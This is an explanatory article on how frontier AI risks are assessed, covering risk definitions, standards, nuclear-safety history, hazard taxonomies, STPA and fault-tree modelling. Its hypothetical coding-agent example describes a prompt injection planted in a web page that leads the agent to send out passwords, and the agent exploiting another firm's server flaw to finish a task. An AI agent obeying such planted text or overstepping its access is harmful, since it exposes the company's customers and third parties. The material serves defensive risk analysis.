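# How the risks of advanced AI are assessed and ranked

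## What is risk assessment, and why is advanced AI hard to assess?

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity or product, how likely that is and how bad it would be, so that those responsible can decide what to do. Engineers use it for reactors and aircraft, banks for lending, and governments for pandemics and cyber attacks. In recent years, researchers, companies and public bodies have started to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The methods fit poorly in places because they were developed for machines that engineers had designed part by part, and for failures that people could count. Frontier AI systems are not designed that way, and their record of accidents is short.

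### Three questions

Much of the field still works from a definition by two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible course of events takes one line in a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

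*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …, (*s*ₙ, *p*ₙ, *x*ₙ)}

When a cook fries food in hot oil, the oil may spit and burn the cook's hand, a common injury that heals. The pan may also catch fire, and the cook may smother it with a lid. In rare cases, the fire may spread and destroy the kitchen. The risk of frying consists of all three outcomes, along with how likely and how severe each one is.

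For an AI case, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, imagine that a company releases a model able to devise convincing phishing schemes, the fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords. Does anyone adapt it for attacks? Do existing defences catch the new method? Do the attackers get into critical infrastructure? Depending on the answers, the story ends in minor disruption or in a widespread power failure, and each ending needs its own probability and its own measure of damage. (Analysts call a branching diagram of this sort an event tree.)

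People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $100,000 both multiply out to $10, yet few households would treat them alike. This matters especially for AI because much of the dispute concerns events that may be very unlikely and very harmful.

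Kaplan and Garrick also separate a risk from a hazard, which is a source of possible harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it on a liner carries a small one. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. They count awareness as a safeguard. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to put his hand in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Risk in this sense depends on what the assessor knows, so two competent assessors with different information can reach different answers without either making a mistake.

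### Whose losses count

Two international definitions of risk are widely used, and they lead to different assessments of the same AI system. The first comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its guideline *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, covers risk that organisations face and defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be good or bad. The second comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

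Suppose criminals use a company's AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients are injured as a result. Under Guide 51, the injuries count from the start, but under ISO 31000 they count only if they affect the company's objectives, such as avoiding lawsuits. The company may make the safety of strangers one of its objectives, but ISO 31000 does not require it to.

The remedies differ as well. An organisation that follows ISO 31000 can treat a risk by transferring it, usually through insurance. Insurance protects the company's finances but does not make the patients safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) excludes transfer from mitigation because transfer does not itself reduce harm. The paper keeps the general structure of ISO 31000 but uses Guide 51 as its main authority on content. Touzet and colleagues also prefer the safety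 definition because, they argue, advanced AI puts society at risk as well as the developer. ISO/IEC (2002) had already made much the same distinction in a guide to risk vocabulary, which referred readers to Guide 51 for safety matters.

Guide 51's definition of harm seems to exclude discrimination, loss of privacy and corrupted elections unless they damage health, property or the environment. Assessors who care about these problems need a broader definition than the one product safety engineers settled on.

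ISO is revising *Risk management*, so the organisational definition may change. The comment period on the committee draft of a third edition closed on 1 March 2026.

### The stages of the work

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages:

1. Planning produces the scope and objectives of the exercise, and the criteria for deciding later how much risk is acceptable.
2. Identification produces a list of hazards, the events they could lead to, the controls already in place and the possible consequences.
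3. Analysis produces an estimate of likelihood and severity for the items on that list.
4. Evaluation produces a decision, for each risk, to accept it or to reduce it.
5. Mitigation produces the measures that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Whatever remains is the residual risk.

ISO uses "risk assessment" for only the three middle stages and "risk management" for the whole process. The estimates in the third stage need not be numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025) explains in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a qualitative assessment describes risks in words, such as "small" or "bigger than that one". Touzet and colleagues argue that AI risk assessments should include at least some numbers, because numbers make scenarios easier to compare and let analysts attach a degree of confidence to each estimate. They also warn that people give too much weight to a figure that looks precise, whatever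 its basis.

Assessors are supposed to repeat the loop until the risk is tolerable. Under Guide 51, what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values, which can't be measured in a laboratory. The guide also sets an order for the remedies. Designers should first remove the hazard from the design, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions to the user, because guards fail and users ignore instructions. With AI, removing the hazard is the hardest step because of how developers make the systems.

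### From reactors to AI companies

Modern risk assessment owes much to failed attempts to estimate the probability of a severe nuclear reactor accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show that the probability was small but could not produce a credible figure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two further estimates from the 1960s. One contractor, with very little operating data, could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten quadrillion. The agency's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless.

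The prospects improved with a better tool, the fault tree. Bell Labs devised these diagrams in 1962 for the US missile programme, to trace a failure back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. By 1972 the agency was ready to apply them to a whole reactor, and it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of its advisers, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The project employed nearly 60 experts, and its report, the Reactor Safety Study, appeared in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulation of reactors, describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

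According to the NRC's own short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, an outside review of the study praised its method but called some of its calculations indefensible and objected that its executive summary glossed over the uncertainty in reassuring language. The commission disowned the summary. Two months later, in 1979, the Three Mile Island accident happened. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The study was therefore good at finding weak points but much less good at producing the reassuring number its sponsors wanted. Readers of a headline probability for an AI catastrophe might keep that mixed record in mind.

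Koessler and Schuett (2023) proposed carrying this tradition over to AI companies well before most of them had a settled practice. Their paper, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, addressed firms that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and recommended ten: three for identifying risks, five for analysing them and two for evaluating them. Each method had to handle risks to society as well as to the business, and to cope with rare events of great impact. They left out fault trees, which they thought might be too simple on their own for catastrophes in which technical, economic and political causes interact. Koessler and Schuett wrote that risk managers in other industries would find the ten techniques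 obvious, and that the techniques would not be enough for catastrophic AI risk.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology* (2023), offers guidance on managing AI risk for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this standard and its companions mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and that standards committees mostly developed them before general-purpose models arrived.

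### What makes advanced AI different

Under Guide 51, a product safety assessor first identifies the likely users, the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, judging what is foreseeable from the collective experience of people who use such products. These steps are simple for a helmet or a heater, but a frontier model has no single intended use. The same system may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and what it can do depends partly on how users phrase a request and which tools they connect to it. Other firms then adapt the model and build it into their products, which makes it unclear who counts as the producer and who as the user. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems, and such a list would have no obvious end.

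Reactor analysts could study the plant's drawings, but developers of advanced AI have no equivalent. They set up a training procedure that adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers until the output improves, instead of assembling the model from parts with known functions. Touzet and colleagues conclude that such systems are fundamentally less predictable than ordinary engineered ones, and that good behaviour in a laboratory gives little certainty about behaviour elsewhere. Guide 51's preferred remedy, designing the hazard out, is therefore hard to apply, because nobody can yet identify the component that holds the dangerous ability and leave it out.

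Advanced AI is also hard to assess because it changes quickly. Risk assessment normally begins with planning, but a developer who fixes objectives at the start may find that the model has since acquired abilities the plan didn't cover. Ziosi and colleagues describe a tension between settling objectives early and revising them continually, and they see no stable scientific consensus for assessors to rely on in the meantime.

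A long accident record would make up for some of this, but AI does not have one. Analysts also cannot treat every incident as independent of earlier ones. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing attacks on an AI filter. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so their next attempt is better, and a model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

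Kaplan and Garrick faced a version of this problem. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained that no finite list of scenarios can cover everything that might happen, and that the scenarios nobody had thought of were the worrying ones. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a line to the table called "other", with its own probability. We always have some evidence about that probability, because nothing on the line has happened yet. This evidence is useful for a technology that has operated for decades, but tells us very little about a model that is three months old. Kaplan and Garrick also made an argument that also applies to AI, which is that any alternative to building the reactor has unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice.

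### Two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the ignorance described so far is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce. Touzet and colleagues use the term for incomplete knowledge of AI systems and trace it to missing data, the opacity of the models, and unequal access, since outside researchers often cannot examine what the developer can. Whether a given model can write working malware is an example, because someone can test it.

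Deep uncertainty is a worse condition, in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. One example is how a society would change over twenty years if AI systems did most of its research. Another experiment would not resolve the analysts' disagreement, because they also disagree about what its results would show.

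Kaplan and Garrick would have resisted giving up on numbers even there. For them a probability expresses a state of confidence, which one can calibrate against a lottery. Giving something a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed set numbered 1 to 1,000. They argued that when data run short, probability is the only thing left to use. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the principle that two reasoners with the same knowledge must assign the same probabilities. That is a sound ideal for perfect reasoners, but experts on advanced AI read many of the same papers and still disagree widely, and they may give no weight to a figure that another expert can calibrate perfectly well in private.

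### Why a capability score is not a risk

In practice, AI developers mostly measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, rather than the risk it poses. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and use them in place of a limit on risk itself. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, so a capability score should be an input to a risk model, and the model's output should be expressed as harm and its likelihood.

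An example with invented figures shows how the same capability score can lead to very different numbers of breaches. Suppose a model gives attackers a working intrusion method in 60% of attempts. If 200 criminal groups have access, each tries once, and half of the targets are poorly defended, the expected number of breaches is 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60. If the developer vets its customers so that only 10 such groups get access, and repairs leave only one target in ten vulnerable, the expected number is 10 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The model's score is 60% in both cases, but the expected number of breaches differs by a factor of a hundred. Neither figure accounts for the damage per breach or for the breaches the same groups would have managed without AI.

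The score may also be unreliable, because performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) usually reflects several abilities at once. Some harms barely show up in such tests. Ziosi and colleagues mention risks to fundamental rights, which performance alone does not reveal. Developers still have a decent reason to start with capabilities, because they can test a model before release but can only guess how many criminals will want it. A reliable finding that a model cannot do something would also rule out every path to harm that requires that ability. But it is a mistake to treat a high score as a forecast of harm, or a middling one as a sign that the model is safe.

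### Who does the assessing

Three groups assess the risks of AI, and each has something different to protect. Organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, protect their own operations, customers and legal position, and standards like ISO/IEC 23894 suit them fairly well. Developers also have a business to protect, but Koessler and Schuett ask them to assess catastrophic harm to people who may not be their customers. Governments are responsible for the whole population. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite as an example of partly numerical scoring, places threats ranging from pandemics to cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

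When criminals use cloned voices for telephone fraud, a bank counts the customers it has to repay, and a developer counts the calls made with its own model, if it can trace them. Only the government has much reason to count the victims of every model on the market, including those no bank repaid.

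## How are the hazards of advanced AI found?

Banks, developers and governments may count different losses from AI, but each needs a list of what could go wrong before it can estimate the risks. Organisations usually keep this list as a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues say a register should also record the methods and assumptions behind its entries, so that others can check them. Assessors can find hazards by collecting what others have written, examining a system property by property, or studying who controls the system and how. They can also start from the risks a regulator has named.

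### Lists built from the literature

The AI Risk Repository, a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiles risks from existing classifications. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues began with 17,288 articles and reports and kept 43 that proposed a broad classification of AI risks (*The AI risk repository*, 2026). Experts later recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. The 74 documents yielded 1,725 risks, which the team sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomains include unfair discrimination, fraud, environmental harm, overreliance on AI, cyberattacks and weapons, and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

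The figure of 1,725 counts entries, and the same danger can appear many times in different words because the 74 documents overlap. Some entries don't describe a risk, such as one labelled "governance - regulation" that didn't explain what harm regulation would do. The team placed 1,506 entries in a subdomain. They also define AI risk loosely, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with AI, so many of their "risks" are what a safety engineer would call hazards or harms.

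The repository is most useful for showing what other lists of risks leave out. The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. Only 7% of documents covered risks from AI systems interacting with one another. A company can go through the 24 subdomains during a design review and give a reason for each one it skips. The subdomains also help show where documents use the same word for different risks. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and the two need quite different safeguards.

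A second scheme sorts the entries by cause. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. By their count, 62% concern the period after release and 13% the period before it. They don't claim that this makes development safer. The percentages measure what authors wrote about, and nobody has shown that authors write about hazards in proportion to their frequency or severity.

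The repository does not include estimates of how likely or severe each risk is, or explanations of how one risk makes another worse. Other experts have taken on the separate task of ranking its 24 subdomains. The team also left out documents that were not in English or that covered only one type of risk or one industry, so it would have excluded a detailed study of AI in medical diagnosis, even one that described many hazards.

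Incident databases list things that have already gone wrong, so they can't include anything that hasn't happened yet. Ziosi and colleagues mention two, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They warn that many such databases depend on voluntary reports, so the entries may be the most publicised events, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most harmful.

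### Starting from the system

An assessor can't tell from a general list which hazards a particular model has. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to solve this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) by adapting methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Their framework, PRA for AI, is deliberately broad rather than deep, because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

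Assessors begin by documenting the system, including its version, its safeguards and the access they have to it. They then work through four groups of what the framework calls aspects:

- **Capabilities** are the things the system can do, such as planning or using software tools.
- **Domain knowledge** is expertise that could enable harm, for instance in cybersecurity or biology.
- **Affordances** are the connections, permissions and surroundings that let the system act.
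- **Impact domains** are the places where harm ends up: individuals, society and the biosphere.

A path to harm starts in capabilities, knowledge or affordances and ends in an impact domain. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, on the PRA for AI project's website, divides these groups further. Affordances include access control and release process, and impact domains include people's privacy and society's institutions.

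For each aspect of the system, assessors carry out a "bottleneck analysis", in which they hold everything else fixed, imagine that aspect at the highest level it could plausibly reach, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look separately for harm from competence, when the system succeeds at something nobody wants, and harm from incompetence, when it fails at something people want. Wisakanto and colleagues think ordinary tests are better at catching incompetence, because a tester who knows the right answer can recognise a wrong one. In deeper versions of the assessment, assessors also examine pairs of aspects, since two properties that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

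Assessors then trace paths between the system's properties and possible harms. They can start with a property and work out what it could lead to, which is called forward chaining, or start with a harm and work out what would have had to happen first, which is called backward chaining. They use each method to check the other, because if no forward path leads to a harm, somebody may have overlooked a capability.

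### A coding agent with internet access

Suppose a company installs an AI agent that writes and runs code, reads web pages, downloads software packages and holds passwords to some of the company's servers. (The example is invented, but the steps are those of the framework.)

An assessor who starts with access control would imagine that the agent has the widest permissions it could plausibly be given, including the password to the live customer database. A small coding error could then delete real records, which is a hazard of incompetence. For software knowledge, the assessor would ask what an excellent programmer could do with the same connections. The agent might find a flaw in another company's server and use it to finish its task faster, which is a hazard of competence.

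An AI agent with both web access and passwords is more dangerous than one with either alone, because an attacker could plant instructions in a web page to send the passwords out, and the agent might follow them. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which an attacker slips a misleading document into the files an AI system consults, and the system later forwards private data to a stranger.

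Working backwards, the assessor starts with customers' data for sale online. Someone must have copied the database, which required the password. The password was stored where the agent worked, and the agent was reading text from strangers. This suggests keeping the password where the agent can't reach it, a remedy that forward chaining might not have brought up.

The damage could also spread beyond the company. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a scenario in which careless developers misuse a code-writing system, self-replicating scripts exploit further flaws, and the same weakness then appears across critical infrastructure. An assessor who looked only at one customer's agent would miss this, because the harm comes from many organisations using similar code.

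### Banded estimates and the report card

The framework doesn't ask for exact probabilities. Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands, whose lower limits include these:

| Level | Name | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
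| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The death figures come from multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers and rounding, which gives 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this accelerating scale because harm from AI can cascade through society. Some of the published limits look like misprints. Damage is $10 million per death at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the same rate would put level 4 at $400 billion, not the published $40 billion. The limit for job losses falls from 12 million people at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5.

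Likelihood has nine bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, and the estimate covers a stated period such as a year. Return to the planted web page and suppose, with invented figures, that the agent meets one in 1 task out of 1,000, obeys it 1 time in 20, and holds a password that opens customer data in 1 case out of 10. The chance of a breach in a single task is

1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200,000

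If the company runs 100,000 tasks a year and they are independent, the chance of at least one breach during the year is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^100,000 ≈ 39%

The figure for one task belongs in the band from one in a million to one in 100,000, while the figure for the year belongs five bands higher, in the top band of one in ten or more. The two are easy to confuse because the framework's likelihood table explains its odds "per attempt". If a breach would cost $30 million, the scenario has severity level 1 and the highest likelihood level.

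A standard table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. When a team does the work, members make their estimates separately, compare reasons where they disagree, and keep the highest estimate they still find justified after discussion. The report card then gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. It also groups the scenarios under six kinds of societal damage, such as governance breakdown and critical infrastructure failure. Using the maximum rather than an average keeps a grave scenario visible. But a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same overall result as a system with fifty, so readers also need the accompanying matrix, which shows the number of scenarios in each cell.

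It is still unclear whether the framework finds more hazards than a good workshop. In 2025 the tool was an early version of a spreadsheet that users had only begun to test, and Wisakanto and colleagues left studies of its coverage and consistency for later. They acknowledge that it takes a lot of expert time, that outsiders may lack the access it needs, and that its examples may keep assessors from thinking of anything else. The framework's clearest advantage for now is that assessors have to write down their assumptions, so critics can dispute a particular step.

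### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Several older techniques look for departures from a design. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a process and asks what would follow. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team divides a machine into parts and asks how each could fail. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods suit bounded, predictable systems, but a neural network has no list of parts to go through.

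System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for hazards in how a system is controlled. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. For each order, or "control action", they consider four ways it could be unsafe: someone fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they ask what could lead to each unsafe action.

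A human engineer approves each change the coding agent makes before it reaches customers. Approving a change that disables a security check would be an unsafe control action. The engineer may do it because the agent's summary was accurate but too short to mention the check, or because forty requests arrived that afternoon. The model, the server and the engineer have all worked as intended, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts would find nothing. STPA would lead the analyst to examine the summary, which is the engineer's only view of the change. Another unsafe control action is cancelling the agent's passwords an hour after an alarm, when the data has already gone.

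*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends traditional techniques for risks that unfold linearly and STPA for those with feedback loops and cascades. That division seems sensible, though the coding agent example shows that STPA can also help with ordinary failures. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and its results depend on the diagram the analyst draws. For example, an analyst who drew only the company's chain of command would miss a criminal running a stolen copy of the model, because the criminal is outside that chain.

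### The regulator's list

Regulators have to choose, because a developer can't be made to study every imaginable hazard with equal care. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can sign as a way of meeting their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety provisions concern systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Chin reports that the Code names four:

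- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber offence
- loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it
- harmful manipulation

The Code's list covers a narrower range of risks than the repository's. Weapons and cyberattacks are two of the Code's four risks, but the repository groups them in one of its 24 subdomains.

Companies that sign must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. According to Chin, the features that inform the selection include whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, moves fast, compounds or cascades, is hard to reverse, and is asymmetric, so that a few people or events could cause very great harm. Self-spreading malicious software would have most of these features. A slow decline of trust in the news might compound and be hard to undo, but it wouldn't be fast,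 and a company that wanted a short list could find reasons to leave it off. (Whether a company may accept a risk once it has found it is a matter for other rules in the Code.)

Ziosi and colleagues add that the Code directs attention to several sources of risk: a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up), its affordances and the context of its use. They find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and treat affordances and context less systematically. For the coding agent, that would mean testing how well it can hack but checking less systematically which passwords it holds.

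Chin describes frameworks from two other governments. The American framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing particular risks, while the Chinese one separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its applications.

### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, uses the term "orphan risks" for hazards that no company chooses to track in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026). He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. The paper is a preprint that Maynard rewrote from a draft he had produced with one of Anthropic's models.

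Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four risks, including the use of models to change people's beliefs, which had its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed this risk in April 2025, saying that the framework was meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and that it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. In May 2026 much the same risk returned under the name of harmful manipulation, in a document OpenAI wrote to meet new requirements in California and the EU. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime, but regulators had begun to influence the list of risks.

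He argues that a risk tends to stay in a company's own framework if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and if tracking it doesn't put the company at too great a disadvantage to its competitors. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". As a remedy, he proposes treating a risk as a threat to anything people value, which would again include harms that don't arrive as a single catastrophe.

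Short lists can be defended well against part of this criticism. OpenAI moved its work on persuasion to another department, where staff could still investigate abuse, and didn't say that persuasion was harmless. Every risk in such a framework needs tests, thresholds and people to run them, and a company that promised these for 24 subdomains might do most of the work badly. A threshold for persuasion is also hard to set, and without a way to measure a commitment, nobody can check whether the company has kept it. The return of the risk in 2026 shows that the law can change a list, but doesn't by itself show that anyone is safer as a result. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks.

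The defence is weaker on accountability. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, persuasion no longer had published thresholds or a public record of changes, so outsiders could no longer hold the company to a particular response. Limiting the list to catastrophic risks will also tend to exclude harm that builds up in small amounts. A short list is reasonable for deciding which dangers should trigger demanding safeguards agreed in advance, but it is a poor guide to what a company should look for. A company that keeps one should at least say who is responsible for the other dangers.

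### When is a list long enough?

No assessor can prove that a list of hazards is complete. There are still ways to tell that it is incomplete, and the repository's own history contains a good one. Slattery and colleagues used software that learned from their choices and showed them the most promising articles first. They planned to stop when they had met four conditions:

1. They had found every one of a few key papers that they already knew about.
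2. They had screened at least twice as many records as they expected to be relevant.
3. They had screened more than 10% of the total.
4. The last 50 records had contained nothing relevant.

They met the last three conditions, but one of the four key papers was still missing, several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different learning model, the paper appeared within the first two records. If they had relied only on the run of 50 irrelevant records, they would have stopped too early. Hazard assessors can likewise check whether their method finds dangers they already know about, and try a second method when the first seems to have stopped finding new ones.

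Another sign that a list of hazards is nearly complete is that new sources stop adding categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed over 1,000 risks from 56 frameworks, sorted into 23 subdomains. A year later, its *Repository Update* (2025) listed over 1,700 risks in 24 subdomains, so hundreds of new entries had added only one subdomain. This is mildly reassuring, but people who write about AI risk read one another's work, and they may all have overlooked the same thing.

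A method that ecologists use to count fish can also estimate how many hazards have been missed. Suppose two teams list hazards independently, one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so if it has found half of all hazards, there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different hazards, so the teams have missed about 10. But if both teams learned their hazards from the same papers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of missed hazards too small.

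Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to write down why they think they have examined one aspect thoroughly enough before moving on to the next, but set no universal rule for when to stop. Their framework separates dangers that experts understand but have overlooked from dangers that nobody has recognised or understood. More thorough testing and new critics can uncover the overlooked dangers. For the unrecognised ones, Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to keep revising the assessment and leave a generous margin in their estimates, but they accept that no current method can deal with these dangers completely.

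Koessler and Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, recommend taxonomies to reduce blind spots but warn that they can look complete even when no data support them. Ziosi and colleagues list five unsolved problems in identifying risks. Assessors need a systematic way to include affordances, deployment and human behaviour, and better tools for unknown risks and for risks that interact. They have no reliable way to identify unprecedented events, or to foresee harms that appear only after other firms have built a model into their products. Experts also do not agree on how to judge safeguards too new to have a track record. The list is illustrative, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that an area may have few entries because nobody has explored it enough to identify its problems.

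## How is the path from a hazard to a harm modelled?

To find out which hazards matter most, analysts model the risk pathway, the chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm, and estimate how likely each step is. Their methods come mostly from engineering. A single example of AI-assisted cybercrime, in which all the figures are invented, is enough to explain them.

Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups break into companies' networks, lock the files and demand payment, a crime known as ransomware. Each group makes 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm per year is

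1,000 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $100 million

The groups then start using an AI model that writes convincing emails and speeds up their work. Each group now makes 8 attempts a year, and 3% succeed:

1,000 × 8 × 0.03 × $1 million = $240 million

The extra $140 million is the harm due to AI, which analysts often call "uplift".

### Fault trees

A fault tree explains where a figure like 2% comes from. It starts with the event the analyst is worried about, here a successful ransomware attack, and works backwards to the causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all happen, and an OR gate joins causes of which one is enough. If events A and B are independent, so that one doesn't change the chance of the other, the formulas are

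P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction removes the cases in which both happen, which the sum would otherwise count twice.

To succeed, the attackers must get into the network, spread to the machines with the important files, and find that the victim has no working backups. They can get in with a phishing email, which works 25% of the time, or through a flaw in the company's software, which works 20% of the time. Their chance of getting in is therefore 0.25 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.40, where 0.05 is the chance that both methods work. If they spread 25% of the time and backups fail 20% of the time, the attack succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.02.

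Now suppose AI doubles the success rate of phishing to 50% and changes nothing else. The chance of getting in rises to 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.60, and the attack succeeds 3% of the time. Successful attacks rise by only half, mainly because attackers get in through the software flaw no more often than before.

The tree also helps defenders choose what to fix. Analysts look for "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, one for each way in, and both include spreading and failed backups. Better backups therefore protect against both routes, but training staff to spot phishing protects against only one.

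### Event trees and bowties

An event tree runs forwards. It starts with one attempt and branches at each point where the attackers might succeed or fail:

| How the attempt ends | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers never get in | 60% | 40% |
| They get in but can't spread | 30% | 45% |
| They spread, but the victim restores its files | 8% | 12% |
| The victim loses its files | 2% | 3% |

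The fault tree covered only the last row, but a company that restores its files may still lose several days of work. If that costs $50,000 each time, the 400 restorations among 5,000 attempts without AI add another $20 million of harm. (The rest of the example leaves this out.)

A bowtie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Analysts mark the barriers, which are safeguards meant to stop an event on the pathway or limit its consequences. If the central event is attackers getting into a company's network, email filters and software updates belong on the left, and backups belong on the right. The diagram makes uneven defences easy to spot, for example when the company has spent heavily on keeping attackers out but has never tested its backups. Touzet and colleagues also sketch a bowtie for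 people losing control of an AI agent.

### When the steps depend on one another

The calculations so far treat the steps as independent, which they rarely are. A company that neglects its email filters probably neglects its backups too. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful:

| | Careless | Careful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers get in | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| They spread | 40% | 10% | 25% |
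| Backups fail | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| The whole attack succeeds | 8.4% | 0.1% | 4.25% |

The averages for the three steps are the same as in the fault tree, but the attack now succeeds 4.25% of the time instead of 2%, so an analyst who multiplied the averages would underestimate its chance of success by more than half.

A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. Its nodes stand for uncertain facts, and its arrows show which facts influence which others. Here an arrow would run from "how careful the company is" to each of the three steps. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that influence it.

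The network also lets analysts update their estimates with new evidence. If they learn that attackers have got in, the chance that the company is careless rises from 50% to (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.4 = 75%, by Bayes' theorem. The chance that the attackers will spread also rises, from 25% to 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 32.5%.

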